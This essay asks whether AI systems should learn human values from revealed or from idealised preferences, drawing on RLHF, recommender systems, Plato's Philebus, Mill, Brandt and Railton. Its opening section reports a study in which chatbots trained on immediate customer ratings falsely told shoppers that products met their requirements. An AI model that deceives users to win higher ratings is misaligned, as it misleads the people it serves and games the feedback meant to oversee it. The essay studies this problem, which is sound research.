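# Revealed and idealised preferences as sources of human values for AI

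## What it means to take values from choices

Revealed preferences and idealised preferences are two sources from which an AI system could learn what people value. A revealed preference is a ranking of options that an observer infers from what a person chooses, clicks or buys. An idealised preference is the ranking that person would have under ideal conditions, usually full information and sound reasoning. Economists and moral philosophers have long argued over the two, and both appear in Plato's *Philebus*, in an argument about the good based on what every creature would choose. The dispute now matters to AI alignment, the field of making AI systems act reliably in line with human values, because developers train most of today's systems on people's choices and ratings.

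Suppose a man wants a television with 8K resolution, which gives a very sharp picture. He asks a shop's chatbot and reads in its answer that two of the three sets on offer have 8K. He buys one of those two and gives the chatbot a high rating. When the television arrives, he finds it doesn't have 8K. He would now give the chatbot a low rating and return the television.

The case comes from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained small language models on the satisfaction of simulated customers at the end of a conversation, and the models gave false assurances of this sort. They then recruited 200 people, half of whom shopped with a chatbot trained in that way. Each participant received a requirement such as 8K resolution, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, and everyone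 rated the service again. With this chatbot, the average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65. The researchers measured regret by letting buyers keep or return the item, and the regret rate was 64 percent.

An AI could learn from either of the shopper's two verdicts on the television. The later one looks better because he knew more when he gave it, but it comes only after he has spent the money. The early one is available immediately and takes almost no effort to collect. The later verdict might also change again if he learned another fact, such as that he cannot tell 8K from 4K from his sofa. A developer who prefers the later verdict has to explain why the correction should stop after one fact.

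### Choice, preference and utility

A choice is the act of taking one option from those available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this person prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to someone, unlike the claim that X is better than Y, and comparative because it relates two things, unlike the claim that X is good.

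Economists assign each option a number, called its utility, so that the preferred option always has the larger number. Utility used to mean an amount of pleasure, but in modern economics it no longer does. In the simplest version, only the order of the numbers matters, so any other numbers in the same order would work equally well. Economists also assume that the chooser can compare any two options and that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.

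How choice relates to preference is disputed. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choice, without any reference to mental states. On that view, a shopper's preferences are just the pattern of what he picks, not something further that his purchases give evidence of. The opposing camp, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls mentalists, hold that preferences are states of mind and choices are actions, and that what a person picks also depends on his beliefs about what he will get.

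The television example supports the mentalist view, at least for learning values. From the receipt alone, an observer could conclude either that the man would rather have a set without 8K than the money he paid, or that he would rather have an 8K set than the money and mistook this set for one. Both conclusions fit the purchase, but they lead to opposite advice the next time he shops. To choose between them, the observer needs to know or guess what the man believed.

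### Five kinds of preference

| Kind | What it is | The shopper |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed preference | The ranking inferred from what a person actually chooses, clicks or buys | He bought the set, so he ranks it above the other two and above keeping his money |
| Stated preference | What he says he prefers when someone asks | He tells the chatbot that he wants 8K |
| Endorsed preference | What he says he would ideally want to want | He wishes he cared less about screens and more about reading |
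| Informed preference | What he prefers once he has the facts that bear on the choice | Knowing that the set lacks 8K, he would rather return it |
| Idealised preference | What he would prefer under ideal conditions, usually full information and sound reasoning | Nobody knows; possibly a cheaper set, or no television |

Economists usually trust revealed preferences over stated ones. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, Stafford notes that people may say they would pay more for healthy food and then order the cheap burger at every meal, or ask for a town centre with independent bookshops and buy their books online. He grants that judging people by what they do captures some of the truth, but not all of it. The shopper is an exception to the economists' rule, because his stated wish for 8K was a better guide to his later judgement than what he bought.

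His two ratings are also things he said. The first is an immediate rating, and the second is a hindsight rating, which a person gives after learning how the choice turned out. A hindsight rating is a practical way to estimate an informed preference, but its accuracy depends on which facts the rater learns. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, the buyers learned whether the item met one requirement, which the researchers had given them.

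Endorsed preferences are preferences about other preferences. Ashton and Franklin (2022) call them meta-preferences and give the example of someone who enjoys a film but wishes he didn't, which they class as a guilty pleasure. Another example is an addict who would prefer not to want to smoke. Papers use the term "ideal preferences" in different senses. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, use it for what people ideally want, as opposed to the preferences they act on. Those people may not have the facts. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, uses it for what people would desire if they were rational and informed.

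The preferences a person endorses can differ from the ones they would have if they were better informed. A man may wish he had the discipline to take a daily supplement because he falsely believes it protects his heart. He endorses that aim, but he would drop it if he learned the truth. A smoker who has read all the research may still want a cigarette and wish he didn't. He already has the relevant facts, and they have not removed a preference he does not endorse. So a survey that asks people what they ideally want cannot show what they would want if they knew more, and giving people the facts does not show which of their wants they endorse.

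An idealised preference must meet stricter conditions than either. In a 1989 definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the philosopher Richard Arneson describes it as what a person would prefer after thorough deliberation with all the pertinent information, "in a calm mood, while thinking clearly and making no reasoning errors". The definition includes the calm mood because of people like the smoker. No one has ever deliberated about a whole life under these conditions, and there seems to be no easy way to infer what someone would want under them from their actual preferences and circumstances. Researchers can observe informed preference, a more modest version, by giving people some facts and seeing how their preferences change.

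None of the five is the same as what is good for the person. In *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) use a separate term, "normative preferences", for preferences that represent a person's actual interests. They treat informed preferences as one of several kinds of evidence about those interests. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) goes further, using David Hume's argument that a person can have full information, reason correctly about how to reach his ends, and still have ends that harm himself or other people.

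### Why a choice may differ from an idealised one

A person's choices may differ from those he would make under ideal conditions because he lacks information, gives in to temptation, or has poor options.

The shopper wanted a sharp picture throughout. Because he lacked a fact, he misjudged which television would give him one, and once he has that fact he can correct the choice himself.

Temptation can reverse a person's preferences. Suppose a man prefers one apple today to two apples tomorrow, but also prefers two apples in 51 days to one apple in 50 days. Fifty days from now, if he still weighs delays the same way, he will want to switch to the single apple because it is available immediately, even though he has learned nothing new about apples. Psychologists and behavioural economists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a future good falls steeply over the first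 short delay and more gently after that.

A person's choices can be misleading when her options are limited. If a tenant rents a damp flat because she can afford no other, her choice shows that she prefers it to the street, not that she likes damp flats or doesn't mind them. After enough years she may stop minding, and then even her stated preference is misleading, because she has adjusted her wants to fit what she could get. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen as saying that people who have had few opportunities and little hope reconcile themselves to deprivation more easily than people from more fortunate circumstances.

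More information solves only the first of these problems. The man already knows about apples, so telling him about them adds nothing, though it may prompt him to guard against future weakness. A list of dry flats would not help the tenant afford one. However, Gabriel describes people in her position as mistakenly believing that they may hope for no more, and information can correct that belief. She might then want a better flat and still be unable to pay for it.

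Beshears and colleagues list five conditions that make revealed preferences more likely to differ from real interests: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose costs and benefits fall at different times. Complexity, inexperience and marketing mostly affect what the chooser knows or misunderstands, while differences in timing allow for temptation. Passive choice, as when an employee stays in the employer's default savings plan, doesn't fit neatly into any single category. The employee may not know that there are alternatives, or may keep putting off looking into them.

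### How AI systems take values from choices

The main method for chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers start with a language model that already writes fluently and usually train it first to imitate good answers. People then repeatedly compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 such comparisons for each of their tasks, with a larger language model playing the customer. Developers use people's picks to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives higher scores to answers people would probably prefer. They then adjust the chatbot by trial and error so that its answers score higher, commonly with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot directly on the comparisons. Others have an AI system make the comparisons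 instead of people.

Training on user ratings strengthens whatever behaviour raised the rating. If a shopper rates the conversation before his television arrives, a false promise of 8K resolution raises his rating just as a good recommendation does, so the training reinforces both without distinguishing between them.

Recommender systems, which pick the videos, posts and products that people see online, make a similar inference from different data. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), many researchers model recommendation as showing users the items they are most likely to engage with, presuming that users find those items most rewarding. Clicks and purchases are straightforward examples of revealed preferences. The comparisons in RLHF are a borderline case. The rater does choose, but only between two texts, and he usually has no stake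 in either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues class such direct comparisons as stated preferences.

Both cases require the assumption that satisfying the preferences in the data amounts to serving people's values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this outlook "preferentist" and reject it, but it remains the norm. Li finds that most widely used AI systems rely on it, explicitly or implicitly, and *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) still describes it as the dominant technical paradigm in alignment. The assumption also serves as a moral defence of recommender systems, since giving users what they prefer would seem to make them better off. Khosrowi and Beck dispute that defence in *Like It or Not* (2026).

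### What each kind of evidence can show

Philosophical argument can test whether the idea of an ideally informed chooser is coherent, and whether such a chooser's wants would have any authority over the actual person's, but it cannot establish what anyone would choose. Formal results start from a model of how people choose and prove what an observer could infer from their choices if the model were true. They can also prove that no amount of data would settle some questions, which no experiment could do.

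Comparisons of informed and uninformed people measure the effect of information. They come closest to directly testing the shopper's case, but the researchers decide which facts count, and they can learn little about temptation or poor options from a difference between the groups. Experiments with AI can hold a system fixed and change only the kind of preference it learns from, so they are good evidence about causes. However, their settings are artificial, and the customer may be another language model or a volunteer who is not really buying the television.

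Records of deployed systems show how very large numbers of people spend their own time and money. But companies tend to change several things at once and to publish the results that suit them. Click logs also don't show what users would have wanted on reflection. To learn that, someone has to ask them or wait to see what they return.

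## Plato's argument from what every creature would choose

Plato's *Philebus* is a late dialogue about what makes a human life good. Its speakers are Socrates, the hedonist Philebus, and Protarchus, who takes over the defence of pleasure when Philebus withdraws. In Harold North Fowler's 1925 translation, Philebus holds that enjoyment and pleasure are good for all living beings, while Socrates holds that wisdom, thought, memory, right opinion and true reasoning are better for everyone capable of them (11b–c, in the page numbering of a 1578 edition, which scholars use with any translation). Socrates and Protarchus agree to look for a condition of the soul that can make life happy for all human beings, and they allow that a third life may prove better than the two they are defending.

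### Three marks of the good

Socrates says a god has reminded him of hearing, perhaps in a dream, that the good is neither pleasure nor wisdom but a third thing better than both. Before testing this, he and Protarchus agree on three marks of the good (20d). The good is complete. It is sufficient, so whoever has it needs nothing else. And every intelligent being pursues it and takes no interest in anything that doesn't include it. Protarchus accepts all three immediately, and Socrates gives no argument for them.

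At 22b, Socrates restates the third mark by saying that the good must be something every creature would choose if it could have it throughout its life (the universal-choice test).

*Plato's Philebus* (Rudebusch 2023), a commentary on the Greek text, draws on Bury's 1897 edition to explain how the three marks differ. Completeness concerns a thing's own nature, sufficiency concerns what someone needs, and being worth choosing concerns the thing's value to someone. Rudebusch also cites another commentator, Delcomminette, who holds that anything with one of the marks must have the other two. If so, Socrates can test a candidate for whichever mark is easiest to test, and reject the candidate if it lacks that mark.

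### Protarchus changes his answer

Socrates begins by considering a life of pleasure without any wisdom and a life of wisdom without any pleasure. If pleasure is the good, the life of pleasure will need nothing more. So if that life turns out to need wisdom, pleasure is not the good.

Socrates asks Protarchus whether he would be willing to spend his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures. Protarchus says of course he would, and he would need nothing else. Socrates suggests that he might need some intelligence, or the power to calculate his wants. Protarchus can't see why, since with enjoyment he would have everything.

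Socrates then points out that in this life, without mind, Protarchus would not know whether he was enjoying himself. Without memory, he could not recall having enjoyed anything, even a moment earlier. Without true opinion, he could not believe he was enjoying himself even as he did, and without calculation he could not work out that he would enjoy himself later. He would be living the life of a mollusc or an oyster. When Socrates asks whether anyone can choose such a life, Protarchus replies that the argument has made him "utterly speechless".

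The offer has not changed. Socrates said at the start that this life would contain no wisdom, but Protarchus had not thought about what that meant. His first answer is a stated preference, and by the end he has an informed preference, at least about what the life lacks. Neither answer is a revealed preference, because he never has to live the life he accepts or refuses.

Protarchus is silent at first and rejects the first life only a few lines later, after Socrates has described the other one, which contains all wisdom and knowledge and a perfect memory but no pleasure or pain. He then says that neither life could ever seem desirable to him or, he thinks, to anyone else.

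Commentators disagree about why Protarchus gives way. Rudebusch thinks that Protarchus still wants as much pleasure as possible. Knowing that one is enjoying oneself, remembering it and looking forward to more are further pleasures, or causes of them, so the oyster's life contains less pleasure than a life with a mind. On this reading, Protarchus is like the shopper who wanted a sharp picture, because he keeps his aim but learns that the option he picked doesn't serve it. O'Reilly (2019), in *Planning for Pleasure*, observes that Plato also frequently argues elsewhere that hedonists will fail to get even the life of pleasure they seek.

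One difficulty is that Socrates offered Protarchus the greatest pleasures, so nothing missing from the life could add to them. Sommerville (2019), in *Attitudinal Pleasure in Plato's Philebus*, notes that Gosling, Frede, Evans and Harte have all raised versions of this objection. Perhaps Protarchus instead discovers that he values thinking for its own sake. Sommerville also doubts this, because Socrates mentions only thoughts about the oyster's own pleasures. If Protarchus had come to value thinking for its own sake, the life of an oyster that could think about mathematics or distant planets should also have appealed to him.

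Sommerville suggests that Protarchus revises his idea of pleasure. He first thinks of it as a raw feeling, but comes to think that human pleasure also requires an attitude towards the feeling, such as welcoming it. The oyster has the feeling without the attitude, so it doesn't have what Protarchus now means by pleasure.

These readings differ on whether the information corrected Protarchus's mistake about means, showed him a second thing that he values, or changed his understanding of what he had said he wanted. Plato's text doesn't settle the matter, because Protarchus never gives his reason.

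Protarchus gives no reason for refusing the life of wisdom either, and Socrates offers no comparison like the one with the oyster. Rudebusch supplies a similar argument, that a person who wanted to know everything would have to know pleasure too, and could not do so in a life without it. Sommerville thinks Socrates gives up the life of pure thought because he accepts Protarchus's new conception of pleasure, in which some thinking belongs to pleasure, so the two lives can no longer be kept apart.

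### The mixed life and the concession

Socrates next offers a life that combines pleasure with wisdom. Protarchus says that everyone will prefer it to a life of either one alone. Socrates infers that neither of the separate lives contained the good, because a life that did would have been sufficient and perfect, and every living creature able to live that way would have chosen it.

Plato then has Socrates say that if any of us chose differently, we would be choosing against the nature of what is truly desirable, and doing so unwillingly, "from ignorance or some unfortunate necessity" (22b). Protarchus replies that this seems to be true, and they move on.

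Ignorance corresponds to missing information, and necessity to constrained options. Socrates doesn't mention temptation. A passage in Allinson's *The Homogeneity and the Heterogeneity of the Concept of the Good* suggests why. In the *Protagoras*, an earlier dialogue, Plato rejects the view that a person can recognise the good and still be overcome by pleasure. On this view, anyone who chooses badly has failed to recognise the good, so what looks like temptation is a kind of ignorance.

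Allinson thinks Plato could not hold to this consistently, and cites the story of Leontius in the *Republic*. Leontius noticed some corpses at a place of execution and wanted to look at them. Disgusted by his own wish, he resisted for a time, then opened his eyes wide, cursed them, and ran up to the bodies. He knew the facts, and nobody forced him. If people like Leontius exist, Socrates needs either a third excuse at 22b or a very broad sense of "ignorance".

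Socrates concludes only that pleasure is not identical with the good. Philebus replies that Socrates's own candidate, mind, fails for the same reasons. Socrates accepts this of his own mind but not of the true and divine mind. The rest of the dialogue is about whether mind or pleasure deserves second place for having more to do with making the mixed life good. In the final ranking, measure comes first, proportion and beauty second, mind and wisdom third, the sciences, arts and true opinions fourth, and pure, painless pleasures fifth.

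### Cattle, horses and the many

At the very end of the dialogue, Plato returns to what creatures pursue. Socrates says that pleasure would not come first even if all the cattle, horses and other beasts testified for it by chasing enjoyment (67b). Most people, he says, trust these animals the way augurs trusted the behaviour of birds to foretell events, and think the lusts of beasts are better evidence than the thoughts of people inspired by the philosophic muse.

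An animal's pursuit of pleasure is about as pure a case of revealed preference as possible, since no one can ask a horse what it would want on reflection. Socrates denies that this pursuit shows what is best in a human life.

This is consistent with 22b, where he appealed to the choice of all living creatures, because he meant only those able to live the life in question. A horse cannot live a life that includes wisdom, so it is not rejecting wisdom when it pursues pleasure. Similarly, the tenant in the damp flat was not rejecting a dry one, because she could not afford one.

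That explanation works for the horses but not for the many, who are human beings and could have both pleasure and wisdom. Socrates therefore has to find something wrong with their judgement. He objects that they rely on poor witnesses, and he prefers the testimony of people who have done philosophy. This idea is close to the experienced judge of *Republic* IX and to John Stuart Mill's competent judges. A hedonist may reasonably ask why philosophers should be the witnesses.

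### Which creatures choose

Translations of 20d differ on what pursues the good. Fowler has "every intelligent being", while Hackforth's 1945 translation, which Allinson quotes, has "every creature that recognizes it". Grote prints the Greek in a note in *Plato, and the Other Companions of Sokrates*: *pan to gignōskon auto thēreuei*, which means word for word "everything that knows it hunts". The "it", *auto*, can belong to either verb. Fowler takes it with the hunting, so that everything that knows, meaning every intelligent being, hunts the good. Hackforth takes it with the knowing, so that everything that recognises the good hunts it. Rudebusch sides with Hackforth and writes "anything aware of the good".

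On Fowler's reading, an observer could identify the choosers without a view of what the good is, because he could recognise intelligence in other ways. But Hackforth's reading would require him to know first whether a creature had recognised the good, and it is hard to see how he could find that out except by watching what it pursued.

The Greek at 22b has *pasi phytois kai zōois*, "all plants and animals", which Fowler shortens to "all living creatures". Plants are an odd group to include alongside Protarchus. Rudebusch points out that in the *Timaeus* Plato allows them sensation and desire but no thought, so they can't compare one life with another. The next condition, that the creature be able to live this way throughout its life, excludes both plants and horses from the mixed life.

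The argument also leaves out the gods. At 33b Socrates and Protarchus agree that the most godlike life is free from pleasure and pain, a passage that Sommerville contrasts with the earlier verdict for the mixed life. The concession about ignorance and compulsion could not explain away a god's preference for pure thought, because a god is subject to neither. Socrates avoids this problem only because he has already exempted the divine mind at 22c.

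That leaves human beings, who can have both pleasure and wisdom, and this fits the dialogue's opening. Vogt, in *Rethinking the Contest Between Pleasure and Wisdom*, notes that the opening mentions all living beings, then all who can share in wisdom, then all human beings, and she takes the subject to be what is good for humans. On her account, the inquiry starts from the life we would choose and what we should, on reflection, consider best. Protarchus goes further when he says that neither a life of pleasure alone nor one of wisdom alone is desirable for man "or any other living being", but nothing in the discussion shows that an oyster would be better off with a different life.

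Socrates questions only one person, Protarchus, but draws a conclusion about everyone. Rudebusch defends this step by treating Protarchus as an arbitrary subject, just as a geometer can prove something about all triangles by proving it about one, provided the proof uses nothing peculiar to that triangle. Rudebusch contrasts this with Hampton's less charitable reading, on which Socrates refutes only Protarchus.

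The comparison with geometry holds only if Protarchus's answer follows from something everyone shares, such as a need for memory, rather than from his own tastes. Grote, a Victorian historian, thought that by leaving the verdict to Protarchus, Socrates had indirectly accepted Protagoras's doctrine that each man is the measure of truth for himself, a doctrine Plato attacks in the *Theaetetus*. If that doctrine is right, we can't infer anyone else's answer from Protarchus's.

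### Eudoxus and Aristotle on universal pursuit

Eudoxus, a mathematician and astronomer of Plato's time, used the pursuits of all creatures to reach the conclusion that Socrates rejects. Aristotle, in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (Book X, chapter 2), reports his argument:

1. All beings, rational and irrational, strive after pleasure.
2. In every case what is desirable is good, and what is most desirable is best.
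3. Each being finds out what is good for itself, as it finds its own food.
4. So the fact that all of them incline to one thing indicates that this thing is best for all.
5. What is good for all, and what all strive after, is the good.

Aristotle adds that people believed Eudoxus more because of his character than because of his arguments. He was remarkably temperate, so nobody suspected him of praising pleasure because he was fond of it.

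The argument depends heavily on the comparison with food. Aufderheide (2021), in *Eudoxus' Hedonism*, reads Eudoxus as assuming that each animal by nature succeeds in choosing what is good for it. In Aufderheide's reconstruction, the argument is about natural and fitting choices, in which pleasure outweighs pain overall, so an animal may choose something painful if it brings enough pleasure. Eudoxus therefore has an exception much like Plato's, because he can set aside a creature that avoids pleasure as choosing unnaturally.

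Socrates says that if something is the good, all who can have it pursue it. Eudoxus says the converse, that if all pursue something, it is the good. Socrates' claim does not imply Eudoxus's, so Socrates can consistently reject pleasure because informed people refuse a life of pleasure alone, and then decline at 67b to count the horses' pursuit of pleasure in its favour. But if Delcomminette is right that anything with one mark of the good has all three, Socrates also accepts Eudoxus's claim. He then has to argue, against Eudoxus, that the animals' pursuit is the wrong kind of evidence.

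Some of Aristotle's contemporaries attacked Eudoxus's argument by denying that what all creatures desire is good. Aristotle says they are talking nonsense: "What all men think, that, we say, is true." He argues that anyone who tells us to distrust the opinion of mankind can hardly offer a more trustworthy one. The objectors might have a point if only irrational creatures desired pleasure, but rational beings desire it too. He suggests that even the lower animals may have some natural principle, stronger than themselves, that strives after their proper good.

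Aristotle's defence supports less than Eudoxus claimed. If every creature wants pleasure, that is some reason to think pleasure is good. It doesn't show that pleasure is the highest good, since all animals also want food. It also doesn't answer Socrates, who gave Protarchus reasons and not just a rival opinion. He listed what the oyster lacks, and Protarchus could check each item for himself.

### Is the argument circular?

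Suppose a man hears everything that Socrates told Protarchus and still chooses the oyster's life. Socrates can reply that the man chose from ignorance, but he then has to say what the man is ignorant of. He might name a fact, for instance that the man would not remember his pleasures. Someone could tell the man this and see whether he changed his mind. Or Socrates might say that the man is ignorant of the good. In that case the only evidence of his ignorance is his choice, and it has become true by definition that informed people choose the good. No choice could then count for or against the conclusion, and a hedonist could equally declare that everyone who knows the good chooses to be an oyster.

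Hackforth's reading of 20d increases this danger because it limits the choosers to those who recognise the good, and the wording of 22b doesn't remove it. But Socrates handles Protarchus better than his wording in the concession suggests. He names four things that the life would lack, rather than telling Protarchus that pleasure isn't the good and counting him as informed when he agrees. A reader can see that Protarchus has overlooked these things while he is still accepting the offer, so we can judge that he was ignorant without relying on his later change of mind.

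Later in the dialogue Socrates explains how people come to overrate pleasure. Proios argues in *A Story of Corruption* that this account treats hedonism as the result of an illusion. When a person feels pleasure and pain at the same time, the pleasure can appear larger than it is (41d–42c). The most violent bodily pleasures are mixed with pain in this way. They make people jump and shout, call these pleasures the greatest, and think the happiest person is whoever spends as much of life as possible enjoying them (47a–b).

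This gives Socrates a reason to call the hedonist's choice mistaken without assuming that pleasure isn't the good. The reason is a claim about perception, and it could turn out to be false. It also wouldn't apply to a man who wanted a quiet life of painless pleasures without wisdom, because he would not be suffering from this illusion. Socrates would need another reason to call him ignorant.

The rejection of pleasure does not depend on the concession. If the good is what every able and informed creature would choose, one informed refusal rules out a candidate, and Protarchus provides one. But a hedonist can use the concession to argue that Protarchus refused from ignorance, since he has never lived an oyster's life. Grote comes close to this when he says that nobody can imagine an unending series of delicious sensations, so the loss stands out far more clearly than the gain. Socrates had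 described the drawbacks of the life in detail and said very little about its pleasures.

Grote also complains that Socrates' offer was unfair to Philebus. Someone who says pleasure is the highest good may ask for every kind of pleasure, including self-esteem and a sense of security about the future, and for freedom from self-reproach. Socrates offered only sensory pleasures to a man who already wanted the others.

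Socrates needs to show that everyone would prefer the mixed life, but he relies on Protarchus's unsupported claim that there will be no exceptions. Yet Grote mentions Greek philosophers who thought the highest good was the absence of pain, and who would have accepted the painless life of intelligence that Protarchus said no one could want. They had thought about the question, so it would be odd to call them ignorant.

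Necessity may explain their choice better. Grote explains that they saw how common and unavoidable suffering was, and thought freedom from it was as much as anyone could reasonably ask. Perhaps they were settling for the best they thought they could get, and would have accepted a life with pleasure and no pain if someone had offered it. But this is a guess, and one of them might have declined. He would have done so knowingly and freely, so Socrates would have no reason to dismiss his choice except the choice itself.

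Philebus, who is present, may also be a dissenter. He declares at 12a that he thinks and always will think that pleasure wins. After hearing the whole discussion of the oyster, he says only that mind fares no better, and Socrates never asks him which life he would choose.

At 22b Socrates doesn't specify which facts a chooser must know or which options must be open to him. A fairer version of the concession would state both in advance, so that anyone who met those conditions and still chose differently would count as evidence against the conclusion.

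### Sufficiency as a separate test

The best reply on Plato's behalf is that Socrates doesn't have to rely on choice, because he can test whether a life is sufficient without asking who would choose it. Before he puts a single question to Protarchus about the two lives, he says that a life which needs anything further cannot be the good. The argument against pleasure can then run as follows:

1. The good needs nothing added to it.
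2. A life of pleasure without mind lacks the power to know, remember, believe in or foresee its own pleasures.
3. A human life needs these powers.
4. So a life of pleasure without mind is not the good.

None of these steps mentions what anyone chooses. An oyster has no memory, whether or not anyone would choose its life. Choice is a sign of this lack, since people who notice it reject the life. Someone who is ignorant has failed to notice the lack, and we can explain that failure without first saying what the good is. Bury's distinction between the marks helps here because it defines sufficiency by needs, separately from value to a chooser.

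The third step is difficult because a life can lack something without needing it, as the oyster's life lacks toothache, so there has to be a reason to count memory as a need. On Rudebusch's reading, a person who wants the most pleasure needs memory because remembering a pleasure adds to it. The standard is then the amount of pleasure, which a hedonist accepts and which doesn't depend on anyone's choice. But this brings back the objection that the oyster already has the greatest pleasures. Rudebusch replies, in effect, that Protarchus wanted the greatest pleasures throughout his life and that a life without mind could not have provided them. A reader who finds that unconvincing has to say that memory matters apart from the pleasure it brings, and the only evidence for this in the passage is Protarchus's reaction.

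Rudebusch's own account of the three marks also counts against the reply. He says that Socrates tests whether a life is complete by asking whether an arbitrary person would desire it. If Socrates tests sufficiency in the same way, the two tests are not independent.

Human nature could provide another standard. Socrates says that a man without memory or thought would not be living a human life, and Vogt sees in the dialogue a kind of ethics that begins with the question of what kind of creatures people are. If remembering and thinking belong to a human life, people need them whether or not they want them. This answers the charge of circularity, but it makes choice much less important, because the good would then depend on what human beings are. Their choices would be evidence of the good only when they understood themselves correctly.

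Even if the reply succeeds against pleasure, it doesn't show that the mixed life of pleasure and wisdom is sufficient. Protarchus compares that life only with two poorer ones, and it could be better than both and still lack friends. Socrates never asks what is missing from it. Aristotle noticed the problem, and he reports Plato as arguing that pleasure can't be the good because adding wisdom makes a pleasant life more desirable, whereas nothing added to the good can make it more desirable. By the same reasoning, Aristotle says, nothing can be the good if adding another good thing improves it, and he asks what good passes this test and is also one that people can have.

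## Philosophical accounts of the ideally informed chooser

In the *Philebus*, Socrates relies on what informed creatures would choose, but he never specifies what a chooser has to know. To fill this gap, some philosophers consulted real people who had tried the alternatives, while others asked what the person himself would want if he had all the facts and made no errors of reasoning. Theories that define a person's good by what this idealised person would want are called full-information accounts.

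### Judges who have tried both

Experienced judges appear in Book IX of Plato's *Republic*, where Socrates sets out to show that a just life is happier than an unjust one. In *The Republic's Second Question Answered*, McAleer identifies this as the dialogue's second question. Socrates divides people into lovers of wisdom, lovers of honour and lovers of gain, and says that each will call his own life the pleasantest (580d–583a). The money-maker sees no value in honour or learning unless they make money, and the lover of honour thinks riches vulgar.

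The philosopher, the soldier and the money-maker each prefer their own life, so Plato's Socrates looks for the best judge. He says that judging well takes experience, intelligence and argument. The philosopher has known the pleasures of gain since childhood, and he also knows the pleasure of honour, because rich, brave and wise men all have their admirers. But only he knows the pleasure of understanding what truly exists, so Socrates concludes that he will judge far better than anyone else. The philosopher ranks his own life first, the soldier's second and the money-maker's last.

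These qualifications improve on the *Philebus*, because an observer could check whether someone has both earned money and studied geometry without first deciding which is better. However, a merchant could object that the philosopher has only sampled gain, having never spent thirty years building a business and caring about it, and that perhaps the caring is what makes gain pleasant. The philosopher also ranks his own life first, as the other two did. Socrates' companion replies that the wise man speaks with authority when he approves of his own life, but the merchant disputes that authority.

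In chapter 2 of *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill holds that one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer it, and not because they feel morally obliged to. It is also higher in quality if they would not give it up for any quantity of the other, even knowing that it brings more discontent. If these people disagree, the majority decides.

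Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, credits Mill with helping to inspire the later theories. Jeremy Bentham had identified a person's good with pleasant sensation. On Sobel's reading, Mill's test implies that if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, that option is better for him, whatever else is true of them. Mill sets moral obligation aside because a well-informed person may choose to sacrifice himself, which doesn't show that the sacrifice benefits him.

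Mill knew that some people try both kinds of pleasure and then settle for the lower, and he gives two explanations. Some yield to temptation and take the nearer good while knowing it is worth less, which is the cause Socrates left out at 22b. Others have lost the capacity for higher pleasures because their work and company gave them no chance to use it, so they take the lower ones, the only ones they can still get or enjoy.

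Mill's claim about lost capacity may be circular in the same way as Socrates' appeal to ignorance. If a man has given up poetry for cards, Mill needs evidence other than that choice to show that the man can no longer enjoy poetry, for example that he can't follow a poem he once knew well.

Even an honest panel may not share a particular person's preferences. If nine out of ten people who know both opera and darts prefer opera, a person who has tried neither may still be like the tenth. The panel's members also can't compare most ways of living from experience, because nobody has lived more than a few of the lives open to them. Full-information accounts address both problems by appealing to what the same person would choose if better informed.

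### Sidgwick's forecast and Brandt's therapy

In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered defining a person's good on the whole as what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of every course open to him. In a passage that Sobel quotes, Sidgwick asks for "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what it would be like to get the thing desired. A couple who have read that newborn babies wake every two hours have the intellectual part of the forecast, but they may not know how the broken sleep feels until they have lived with it for a few weeks.

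In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a procedure for testing a person's desires. The person takes a desire and repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the times when they could make a difference. Brandt called this cognitive psychotherapy, though it uses only facts and logic, with no therapist to suggest better values. He called a desire rational if it would survive this process. For example, a man who grew up poor might hoard money he doesn't need, then find the urge fading as he keeps reminding himself that his pension is safe.

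However, if the urge never fades, Brandt has to call it rational, even if the man hates it. The same is true of the well-informed smoker's craving, so Brandt's procedure may not remove temptation.

### Railton's adviser

In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton separates the person who has the information from the person whose good is in question. He begins with Lonnie, a miserable traveller in a foreign country who has an upset stomach, is homesick and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse because it is hard to digest. Clear fluids would soon help him and ease his homesickness too.

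Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete knowledge of his own body, mind, history and surroundings, and no defect in reasoning from ends to means. Lonnie-Plus knows what is wrong with Lonnie and how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want, or to seek, if Lonnie-Plus were about to be in Lonnie's actual condition. The likely answer is clear liquids, so these are good for Lonnie, even though he wants milk.

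Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want for Lonnie, not for himself, because becoming fully informed would change his needs. Lonnie could use a doctor's opinion or a guidebook, but Lonnie-Plus already knows what is in them. Greater self-control would also change a person's needs. A perfectly rational version of the smoker could safely keep cigarettes in the kitchen for guests, but he would want his actual self to keep none in the house.

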